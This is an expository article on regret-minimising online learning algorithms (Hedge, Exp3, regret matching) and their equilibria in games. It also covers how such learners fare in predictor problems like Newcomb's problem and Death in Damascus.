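# Regret-minimising learning in repeated and self-referential decision problems

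## Repeated decisions, regret and predictors

Regret minimisation is an approach to learning from repeated decisions. An agent faces the same options many times and adjusts how it chooses until, in hindsight, it could not have earned noticeably more by always choosing the same option. The approach belongs to online learning, the part of machine learning and game theory that studies agents who must act while still learning. Its main guarantees hold without any assumption about where the rewards come from.

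In most of this work, the agent's environment responds only to the agent's past actions, if it responds at all. A separate literature in philosophy studies environments that respond to how the agent decides, where someone predicts the agent's choice and uses the prediction to set the payoffs before the agent chooses. Philosophers have mostly treated these cases as single choices. When the choice is repeated and the agent learns from it, both literatures apply, and the agent can have low regret but still earn low reward.

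### The repeated decision

A repeated decision runs in rounds. In each round, the agent picks one of a finite set of actions using a policy, which is a rule that may be random. For example, a policy might choose the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and the agent then takes whichever action is drawn. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects the outcome, including other players. It determines the reward for each action in that round. The agent collects the reward for the action it took, receives some feedback, and may revise its policy before the next round. A learner, or learning algorithm, is a rule that turns the feedback so far into the next policy.

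*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) defines the two standard kinds of feedback by what enters the learner's record. With full feedback, the learner sees the reward every action would have earned in that round. With bandit feedback, a term that comes from slot machines, it sees only the reward of the action it took. An investor who follows one share tip has full feedback, because they can look up how the others did. A doctor who gives a patient one of two treatments has bandit feedback, because they do not find out how the same patient would have fared on the other. The doctor can compare the two treatments only by sometimes giving each.

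### External regret

The usual yardstick for a learner is external regret: the reward of the best fixed action, minus the reward the learner obtained. Over T rounds,

$$R_T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the learner took in round $t$ and $r_t(a)$ is what action $a$ paid, or would have paid, in that round. The alternative behaviour in the first sum is the comparator. For a learner that randomises, researchers usually work with the expected value of its reward.

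An early use of the idea was choosing between forecasters. James Hannan, the statistician who proved the founding result in 1957, had forecast weather for the US Army during the Second World War (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). Suppose an agent relies each day on forecaster A or forecaster B and earns 1 if that forecaster is right.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
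|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following A pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Following B pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The agent follows | B | A | A | B | A | |
| The agent earns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best fixed action is to follow A, which would have earned 4. The agent earned 3, so its external regret is 1, or 0.2 per round. Its regret against B alone is −1, because it did better than B. An agent with perfect foresight could have earned 5 by switching between the two, but external regret only compares the agent with strategies that take the same action in every round.

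A no-regret learner has an average external regret per round, $R_T/T$, that goes to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Total regret may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows like the square root of $T$, for instance, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For games, Hart and Mas-Colell call this property Hannan consistency and define it as the player's average payoff being, in the long run, at least what the best reply to the observed frequencies of the other players' moves would have earned. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi think the term may have first appeared in Hart and Mas-Colell's 2001 paper. Few people other than Hannan's students knew the details of his 1957 results until computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s.

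The promise is a relative one. If every fixed action pays badly, a learner can earn very little and have no regret at all.

Regret also holds the environment's behaviour fixed. The first sum in the formula uses the rewards $r_t(a)$ from the rounds as they happened, so the comparator faces the same behaviour that the real learner did. This is harmless with the weather, because tomorrow's rain does not depend on whose forecast anyone followed. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) call an environment oblivious if its rewards in each round depend on the player's current action but not on its earlier ones. Against an oblivious environment, regret is the difference between what the player got and what it would have got by following the comparator.

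This interpretation of regret fails when the environment adapts to the learner. An opponent who has watched the learner play B for a week may treat it differently from one who has watched it play A, but the formula credits the comparator with rewards that the opponent set in response to the learner's actual moves. Arora and colleagues describe the comparator as a player who secretly plays one sequence while the adversary keeps responding to another, which nobody could do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction for problems in which actions change the agent's situation, contrasting external regret, which appends the fixed action to the actual history, with policy regret, an alternative measure that replays the history from the start.

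### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this. Nozick's restatement, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974, adds that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it forecasts that the agent will let some random event decide.

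A version of Newcomb's problem for learners needs smaller payoffs and a rule for random policies. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) provides both. In its version, the transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and 0 otherwise.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
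|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 |

Here the predictor knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then draws. Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for artificial agents, because such agents can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with access to their source code can predict their action probabilities.

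The average reward follows in two steps. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p, so 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 more, so 10p + 5. The agent does the former with probability p and the latter with probability 1 − p:

$$p\cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5+5p.$$

An agent that always two-boxes therefore earns 5 per round, while one that always one-boxes earns 10. Yet at every value of p, two-boxing earns exactly 5 more than one-boxing.

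The two kinds of feedback provide nearly the same information in this problem. A one-boxer who receives 10 and knows the rules can infer that two-boxing would have paid 15, and a two-boxer who receives 5 can infer that one-boxing would have paid nothing.

### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) introduced the second standard case, *Death in Damascus*, which adapts a much older tale. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment had always been for Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from a book written weeks in advance from reliable predictions, and that a person dies only if the book names the city they are in. What should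 the man do if he knows this?

Bell and colleagues give the agent 10 for being in a different city from Death and 0 for being in the same one, and again let the predictor know the policy. An agent that stays in Damascus with probability d survives whenever its own draw and the predictor's differ, so it earns 20d(1 − d) on average. Always going to the same city earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average, more than any other policy. The best policy therefore has to randomise, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where it takes the same action every time.

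### How CDT and EDT answer Newcomb's problem

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) brings Newcomb's problem into research on learning and attributes the problem's difficulty to a conflict between two principles. The first, dominance, is to choose the option that does better whatever the state of the world. The second is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The two main decision theories differ over which probabilities to use in that average.

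Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a good decision as one that "aims for the good and not just signs of the good." The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that, so the agent evaluates both acts using the same probability f that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth 10f and two-boxing 10f + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 for every value of f, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, in agreement with dominance.

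Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen, treating the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time about either choice, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.5, so EDT recommends one-boxing. With these stakes, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 75 per cent. With Nozick's million, the threshold is only 50.05 per cent, and at 95 per cent accuracy the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts one-boxing at 950,000 and two-boxing at 51,000.

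After more than fifty years, philosophers have not settled which answer is right. Of the first 148 readers who sent Gardner's magazine an attempted solution, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing.

### Why these problems are self-referential

In an ordinary decision problem, one can work out what each option is worth without knowing how the agent chooses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees images but is not part of the game. A problem with a predictor lacks this separation because the environment contains a model of the agent, so an option's value can depend on how the agent chooses. For example, one-boxing is worth 10p, where p depends on the agent's policy. Such an environment is policy-dependent, meaning that its rewards depend on the policy as well as the action.

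Self-reference can make it impossible to learn the value of each option before choosing. Suppose the man in Damascus always chooses a city without randomising, Death always predicts him correctly, and he knows where Death will be. He then knows which city he will be in and that the other city is better. But if he goes to the better city, Death's prediction was wrong, which contradicts the assumption that Death always predicts correctly. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) compare such contradictions to the liar paradox and attribute them to the assumption that a rational agent already knows every logical truth, including truths about its own choice. They propose studying agents that learn over a sequence of decisions instead. They also observe that games have the same elements, because each player's environment includes other players trying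 to predict what that player will do.

The predictor can be as ordinary as other drivers on the road. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving may well look best in this trial. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully and people come to know it, some of them will respond to that policy by cutting the cars off, and careful driving will then work less well than the trial suggested.

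### Regret in front of a predictor

Once the box is sealed, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every round, so external regret in the repeated Newcomb problem is 5 times the number of rounds in which the agent one-boxed. An agent that one-boxes in all of five rounds earns 50, but two-boxing with the same full boxes would have earned 75, so its regret is 25. An agent that always two-boxes earns 25 and has no regret, because one-boxing with the same empty boxes would have earned nothing. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, the average reward is 5 + 5p and the average regret is 5p, so both increase with p.

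This happens because adding the same amount to the reward of every action in a round leaves regret unchanged, a property that *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) uses for mathematical convenience. A full opaque box adds 10 to the reward of both actions, so the whole benefit of being predicted to one-box cancels out of the regret, and only the 5 in the transparent box remains.

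Zero regret goes with the best policy in Death in Damascus, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where it goes with the worst. An agent that always stays in one city earns nothing and has a regret of 10 a round, since the other city was safe every time. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns 5 a round on average. It would have averaged the same by staying in either city throughout, against the same predictions, so it has no regret on average.

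These calculations apply to agents with a fixed policy. A learner starts without knowing the actions' rewards and revises its policy over time, so the predictor has to forecast a changing policy. What does a regret-minimising learner end up doing in such an environment, and does that behaviour benefit the learner?

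## No-regret algorithms and what they converge to in ordinary games

In an ordinary game, a player's reward depends only on the actions that the players take, and game theorists know a good deal about what no-regret learners converge to. A learner that always takes the action with the highest total reward so far does badly in some environments. For example, action A might give a reward of 0.5 in the first round and action B a reward of 0. In each later round, the action with the lower total gives 1 and the other gives 0. The learner then earns nothing after the first round, while always playing A or always playing B would have averaged about 0.5 per round. Better algorithms randomise and change their policy gradually.

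### Hedge

Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm of 1997, a form of multiplicative weights, needs full feedback. It gives each of N actions a weight of 1 at the start and repeats two steps. It draws an action with probability proportional to its weight. Then, once it has seen what every action paid, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with that action's reward:

$$p_t(a)=\frac{w_t(a)}{\sum_b w_t(b)},\qquad w_{t+1}(a)=w_t(a)\,e^{\eta r_t(a)}.$$

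The learning rate η sets how strongly one round's rewards change the policy. If η is about 0.69, a reward of 1 doubles an action's weight. With the two forecasters from the earlier table, Hedge then follows A with probability 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3 over the five rounds. Its expected total reward is 3, one less than A's. In round 4 both forecasters were right, so both weights doubled and the policy did not change. Hedge's policy, like external regret, depends only on differences between the actions' rewards.

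For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound comes from following the total weight $W_t$, which starts at N. Let G* be the total reward of the best fixed action and G the expected total reward of Hedge. The final total weight is at least the weight of the best action, $e^{\eta G^*}$. In each round, the total grows by a factor of

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_a p_t(a)e^{\eta r_t(a)}\;\le\; e^{\eta g_t+\eta^2/8},$$

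where $g_t$ is the reward Hedge expects in that round and the inequality is a standard one, Hoeffding's lemma. Multiplying over all rounds gives $e^{\eta G^*}\le N e^{\eta G+\eta^2T/8}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$G^*-G\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large when η is small, because Hedge is slow to leave bad actions, and the second grows with η because Hedge overreacts. Setting $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$ minimises the bound and gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. A simpler argument in Hoefer's lecture slides *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* gives the looser bound $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which grows at the same rate. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the sharper bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

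No algorithm can do much better against every environment. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions pays 1, every learner's expected total after $T$ rounds is $T/2$. The action that happens to pay more often will earn about $0.4\sqrt T$ more than that on average, which is 40 after 10,000 rounds.

### Why the environment must not see the draw

The guarantee depends on the order of moves. In *MW Updates and Implications* (Xu, 2024), the learner fixes its policy, the adversary then sets the costs of all the actions, and the learner draws an action last. The adversary may know the policy, since the proof above works for any rewards, but it must not know which action the learner will draw.

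In *Death in Damascus*, if Death foresees which city the man will draw, the man earns 0 in every round, while the other city would have earned him 10. One of the two cities was therefore safe in at least half the rounds, and always choosing it would have earned him an average of at least 5, so every learner has a regret of at least 5 per round against this Death. The same is true of a man who never randomises if Death knows only his policy, because the policy determines his action.

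If the man randomises and Death knows only his policy, Hedge's average regret goes to zero. Always choosing the better of the two cities would average at least 5, so in the long run the man also averages at least 5.

### Exp3

With bandit feedback, the learner cannot update the weights of actions it did not take. Exp3, which Auer and colleagues published in 2002, runs Hedge on estimated rewards instead:

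$$\hat r_t(a)=\begin{cases} r_t(a)/p_t(a) & \text{if } a=a_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the learner is a doctor who gives the second of two treatments to one patient in ten. To make up for trying it so rarely, the doctor divides each reward from that treatment by the probability of giving it. When a patient recovers on the second treatment, for a reward of 1, the doctor therefore records a 10 for it. For every patient who got the other treatment, the doctor records a 0 for the second treatment. If the second treatment always works, these entries average 1, which is its true average reward.

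The estimates are right on average but noisy, especially for rare actions. The original Exp3 therefore mixes in a little uniform random choice, which keeps every probability away from zero. Because the learner sees one reward instead of $N$, the regret bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt N$ and grows like $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. This factor hardly matters with two actions, but it is about thirty with a thousand.

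### Regret matching

Regret matching chooses each action with a probability proportional to the learner's regret for not having always taken it, counting negative regrets as zero. After the five rounds in the forecaster table, the agent's regret was 1 against A and −1 against B, so regret matching would follow A with probability 1 in round 6. Hedge with the doubling rule would follow A with probability 4/5.

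The idea comes from David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956, which concerns a player who receives several payoffs at once and wants to steer their average into a given region, whatever the opponent does. Here the payoffs are the regrets against each action, and the region is the one where none of them is positive. Let $R^+(a)$ be the positive part of the regret against action a. In the next round, that regret changes on average by $r(a)-g$, where g is the expected reward of the policy. Because the probabilities are proportional to $R^+$,

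$$\sum_a R^+(a)\,\big(r(a)-g\big)=0.$$

The vector of changes is perpendicular to the vector of positive regrets. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the regret vector grows by at most N per round, so after T rounds no regret exceeds $\sqrt{NT}$ on average. This bound is weaker than Hedge's when there are many actions, but regret matching has no learning rate to set.

### What low external regret implies for a game

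When several no-regret learners play each other, each one's environment consists of the others. Their separate guarantees then constrain their joint behaviour in a way described by coarse correlated equilibrium. In this setting, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution μ and tells each player their part. Before hearing it, each player may promise to obey or commit to one fixed action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a fixed action.

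The proof that no-regret play leads there takes one line. Let $\mu_T$ be the frequencies with which the players took each joint action in T rounds, and let $u_i$ be player i's payoff. For any fixed action b,

$$\mathbb E_{\mu_T}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b,a_{-i,t})-u_i(a_t)\big]\le\frac{R_T^i}{T},$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions and $R_T^i$ for player i's external regret. If every player's average regret goes to zero or below, no commitment to b is worth anything in the limit. As Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, puts it in an identity, the most any player could gain by such a commitment equals the largest regret among the players divided by T. A bound on regret is therefore also a bound on how quickly play approaches equilibrium.

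The same identity also shows that regret vanishes whenever the frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Vanishing external regret alone therefore cannot narrow the outcome beyond the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which is large in many games. The frequencies may also keep changing within this set without converging.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the set contains a single point. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and a version with the same numbers as the Newcomb table pays player 1 as follows:

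| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 15 | 5 |

Player 2's payoffs mirror these. Defecting always yields 5 more than cooperating, just as two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. Against any opponent, external regret is therefore 5 times the number of rounds in which the player cooperated, so a no-regret learner's share of such rounds must go to zero. If both players are no-regret learners, their play converges to mutual defection, which gives each of them 5 a round, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 10.

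Hedge converges quickly to defection. With the learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds and payoffs up to 15, it starts by cooperating with probability one half. That probability falls below 2 per cent after 500 rounds, and Hedge cooperates only about 89 times on average over all 10,000. These figures are the same whatever the opponent does.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to criticise external regret in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. In their version, mutual defection gives each player 0.2. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last move, get 0.6 each, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This is because external regret counts what a player would gain by defecting against a cooperator in each round but ignores the retaliation that would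 follow.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

An agent can also have low external regret while making obvious mistakes. Suppose a third forecasting service, C, resells A's forecasts for a fee of 0.1. The agent follows C on the half of the days when A is right and B is wrong, and follows B on the other half, when B is right and A is wrong. It averages 0.95, while no fixed action averages more than 0.5, so its external regret is well below zero. Yet it would have averaged 0.05 more per round by following A whenever it followed C.

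Swap regret counts this. It asks, for each action j, how much more the learner would have earned by taking some other action k on exactly the occasions when it took j, and adds up the best replacements:

$$\text{swap regret}=\sum_j\max_k\sum_{t:\,a_t=j}\big[r_t(k)-r_t(j)\big].$$

With only two actions, "always take k" and "replace j by k" have the same effect, since the learner was already taking k in all the other rounds. External regret is the larger of the gains from the two possible replacements, and swap regret is the sum of the positive gains. Newcomb's problem, *Death in Damascus* and the Prisoner's Dilemma all have two actions, so a learner that eliminates external regret in them also eliminates swap regret.

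Vanishing swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium. The mediator again draws a joint action and tells each player only their own part, but now a player may disobey after hearing it. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by doing so. A traffic light is the usual example, and the lecture slides *Dynamics and Equilibria* (2026) give it numbers. When two drivers meet at a crossing, stopping costs a driver 1, while going costs nothing if the other stops and 5 if both go. A light that tells one driver to go and the other to stop, with each driver getting green half the time, is a correlated equilibrium. The driver with a red light knows that the other is going and prefers a cost of 1 to a cost of 5. The driver with a green light knows that the other is stopping, so going costs nothing. The average cost is 0.5 each. Without a light, the drivers could each stop with probability 0.8. This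 is the only equilibrium in which both randomise independently, and it costs each of them 1 on average.

The argument from regret to equilibrium is the same as before, with "replace j by k" instead of "always take b". In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all the players' replacement regrets vanish. They credit Foster and Vohra with the first procedure of this kind, in 1997.

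Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, from 2000, is a form of regret matching with some inertia. A player who has just taken action j works out how much higher their average payoff would have been had they taken k every time they took j. If that amount is positive, they switch to k with a probability proportional to it, and they repeat j with the remaining probability. If every player follows this rule, the frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. A second version, in which the player draws from the long-run distribution of the switching rule instead of making one switch at a time, removes the player's regrets whatever the others do. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts the idea to players who see only their own payoffs and do not know how many opponents they have.

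Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any external-regret algorithm into a swap-regret one, which *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) sets out. The learner runs N copies of the algorithm, one for each action, and copy j is responsible for the occasions on which the learner takes j. In each round copy j proposes a policy $q_j$. The learner then looks for a policy p that satisfies

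$$p(k)=\sum_j p(j)\,q_j(k)\quad\text{for every } k.$$

Such a policy p always exists, because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Drawing an action from p is the same as drawing a copy j with probability p(j) and letting that copy choose the action. The learner credits copy j with a share p(j) of the round's rewards. Copy j has low external regret, so no single action would have done much better than copy j on its share. Summing the regrets of the N copies bounds the swap regret.

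### Zero-sum games

When one player's gain is the other's loss, low external regret is enough to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent policies from which no player gains by changing alone. Let u(x, y) be what player 1 wins on average when the players use policies x and y. Write $\bar u$ for player 1's average winnings over T rounds and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the players' average policies. Player 1's regret limits how much any policy could have won against $\bar y$, and player 2's regret limits how far any policy could have held player 1 down:

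$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)=\bar u+\frac{R^1_T}{T},\qquad \min_y u(\bar x,y)=\bar u-\frac{R^2_T}{T}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gap of $(R^1_T+R^2_T)/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if both players are no-regret learners. Each average policy is then nearly a best reply to the other.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which it makes no difference in such a game which player has to reveal their policy first, follows as well:

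$$\min_y\max_x u(x,y)\le\max_x u(x,\bar y)\le\min_y u(\bar x,y)+\frac{R^1_T+R^2_T}{T}\le\max_x\min_y u(x,y)+\frac{R^1_T+R^2_T}{T}.$$

The right-hand end cannot exceed the left-hand end by more than the regret term, since moving second is no disadvantage, so the two must be equal as T grows. A single no-regret learner also secures this common value on average against any opponent, whether or not the opponent is a learner. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, trace the poker programs that beat professional players to this connection between regret and equilibrium.

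### Averages converge, but play may not

These results describe play averaged over time, and what the players do in round T can be different. If Death also learns, *Death in Damascus* becomes a zero-sum game in which the man wins 1 if the cities differ and Death wins 1 if they match. In equilibrium, each chooses a city by tossing a fair coin. But if both use Hedge and the man leans towards Aleppo, Death learns to go to Aleppo, the man starts to prefer Damascus, Death follows, and the cycle repeats.

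With a fixed learning rate, the chase moves away from equilibrium. Let m be the logarithm of the man's odds of choosing Damascus and d the same for Death, so that both are zero at a fair coin. If each player learns from the other's policy, Hedge's update becomes

$$m_{t+1}=m_t-\eta\tanh(d_t/2),\qquad d_{t+1}=d_t+\eta\tanh(m_t/2).$$

The function $H=\ln\cosh(m/2)+\ln\cosh(d/2)$ is zero at equilibrium and grows with distance from it. Each step is tangent to a curve on which $H$ is constant. These curves bend inwards around the equilibrium, so a straight step along the tangent always ends further out. So the policies spiral outwards, while their averages stay close to the fair coin.

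Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, report that a large class of standard algorithms, not only Hedge, fails to converge in zero-sum games and may cycle or behave chaotically. Outside zero-sum games, *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) mentions two-strategy congestion games in which multiplicative weights can be chaotic in the formal sense.

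Optimistic algorithms correct for the chase by using the last round's rewards as a forecast of the next. Optimistic Hedge simply counts the latest rewards twice when it sets its policy:

$$p_{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{s\le t}r_s(a)+r_t(a)\Big]\Big).$$

In zero-sum games, the policies of Optimistic Hedge converge to equilibrium, but Cai and colleagues note that they can take arbitrarily long. In their solution, each player runs Optimistic Hedge privately and plays the running average of its recommendations. Payoffs in these games are linear in the opponent's policy, so a player can subtract the contribution of earlier rounds from the rewards they now see and recover the feedback the private algorithm needs. With full feedback, the policies in round $T$ are then within order $\log N / T$ of equilibrium, where $N$ is the number of actions. With bandit feedback, the distance shrinks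 only like $T^{-1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, which still improves on the earlier rates of $T^{-1/6}$ and $T^{-1/8}$.

### Why Nash equilibrium is out of reach in general

All the algorithms above are uncoupled, meaning that a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled dynamics are guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Some uncoupled dynamics can still converge in particular classes of games, such as zero-sum games.

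The theorem does not rule out procedures that search at random. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by the same two authors, shows that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they experiment and remember some of the past. Remembering the last two rounds is enough if the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises. But this is closer to finding an equilibrium by chance and staying there than to improving step by step.

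There are also reasons to expect correlated equilibria instead. Learners all respond to the same history, which coordinates them much as a traffic light would, so their actions need not be independent over time. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) add that a game's correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, while its Nash equilibria are the fixed points of a complicated map. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which most researchers take to mean that no fast general method exists.

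### How quickly learners converge

Hedge's $\sqrt T$ bound allows for the worst possible environment. When all the players in a fixed game are learning, a player's rewards change only because the others' policies change, usually slowly. Optimistic algorithms benefit from this slow change, but plain Hedge does not. Chen and Peng constructed a game with two actions per player in which Hedge's regret still grows like $\sqrt T$. When n players with up to N actions each all use the same algorithm, the bounds on each player's external regret have improved as follows, leaving out constant factors.

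| Year | Algorithm | External regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hedge | $\sqrt{T\log N}$ |
| 2015 | Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt n\,\log N\; T^{1/4}$ |
| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | $n\log N\,\log^4 T$ |
| 2025 | Cautious Optimism | $n\log^2 N\,\log T$ |
| August 2026 | ECHO-OFTRL | $n^{21}\log^4 N$ |
| September 2026 | HOOD | $n^3\log^2 N$ |
| September 2026 | MORM | $\sqrt n\,\log N$ |

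The last three bounds do not depend on T. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently obtained such bounds, using forecasts that draw on more past rounds as the number of players grows. Soleymani and Piliouras needed only the previous round. Their algorithm, MORM, is a version of regret matching that multiplies each action's weight by a correction based on the action's latest reward.

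In November 2026, Ha and Luo's *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* matched the MORM bound using Optimistic Hedge with a variable learning rate. Their algorithm lowers a player's learning rate when the player is doing much better than every fixed action, because one player's very negative regret can offset another's positive regret in the total that the proofs bound. They developed the algorithm in discussions with ChatGPT 6 Pro, which wrote the first proof of the main theorem. With a fixed learning rate, Optimistic Hedge's regret can also stop growing with T, but Dagan and colleagues showed that the level it reaches can be exponential in n times N.

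A constant bound can still be large. For two players with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Soleymani and Piliouras guarantee a regret of at most about 366. Hedge's worst-case bound is lower than that for about the first 386,000 rounds. With Ha and Luo's constants, Hedge's bound stays lower for more than 70 million rounds. Actual regret may be far below any of these bounds, but the fast rates matter most for very long runs and for theory. They also require every player to use the algorithm and to see the exact expected reward of each action. In any other environment, including one that contains a predictor, a learner can rely only on bounds that grow like $\sqrt T$.

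Swap regret is harder to reduce. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) reports that the best guarantee against an arbitrary environment is roughly $\sqrt{NT}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for external regret. When all players use the same algorithm, the bounds have improved in the same way as those for external regret. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, describe the progress from logarithmic growth to a bound by Mai (2026) that is independent of $T$ and polynomial in the numbers of players and actions.

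Even a polynomial in N is too much for a game like poker, where an action is a complete plan for every possible hand and N is astronomically large. Other algorithms depend far less on N, but the number of rounds they need grows much faster as the target regret shrinks. According to *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), a learner facing an arbitrary environment can reduce its average swap regret to ε in about N/ε² rounds, or in about log N raised to a power of roughly 1/ε. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the first bound is 100 million rounds and the second, ignoring hidden factors, is over 200 billion. The second is smaller only when N is much larger or ε is larger.

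## How the source of the prediction changes what is learned

A predictor might read the agent's policy, foresee its next action, or extrapolate from its past actions. In the repeated Newcomb problem, this difference doesn't affect the averages for an agent with a fixed policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, independently in each round, its average reward per round is 5 + 5p and its average external regret is 5p against any of these predictors. But a learner changes its policy, and the policy it ends up with depends on the source of the prediction and on which rewards it sees.

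The predictors also need different information. Extrapolation requires only a record of past play. Reading the policy requires the agent's source code or, as Bell and colleagues point out, enough samples of its behaviour to estimate the probabilities. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a predictor that foresees what a randomising agent will draw would also need the state of the agent's random-number generator and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream.

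### A predictor that reads the policy

Here the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent draws. The best policy, always one-boxing, earns 10 per round, so the agent's shortfall from it is

$$10-(5+5p)=5-5p.$$

This shortfall and the external regret of 5p always add up to 5, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

Hedge lowers the regret. Full feedback shows two-boxing ahead by 5 in every round, so with a learning rate of 0.1, Hedge multiplies the odds of one-boxing by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, each time. Starting from p = 0.5, it one-boxes with probability $1/(1+e^{n/2})$ after n updates.

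| Updates | p | Reward | External regret | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 6.89 | 1.89 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 5.38 | 0.38 | 4.62 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 5.03 | 0.03 | 4.97 |

Over 100 rounds, Hedge one-boxes fewer than two times on average. Its total regret is about 8, but it earns only about 508, while an agent that always one-boxed would have earned 1,000.

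Bandit feedback doesn't change the comparison. At p = 0.6, for example, the box is full 60 per cent of the time, so a learner that sees only its own rewards finds that one-boxing averages 6 and two-boxing averages 11.

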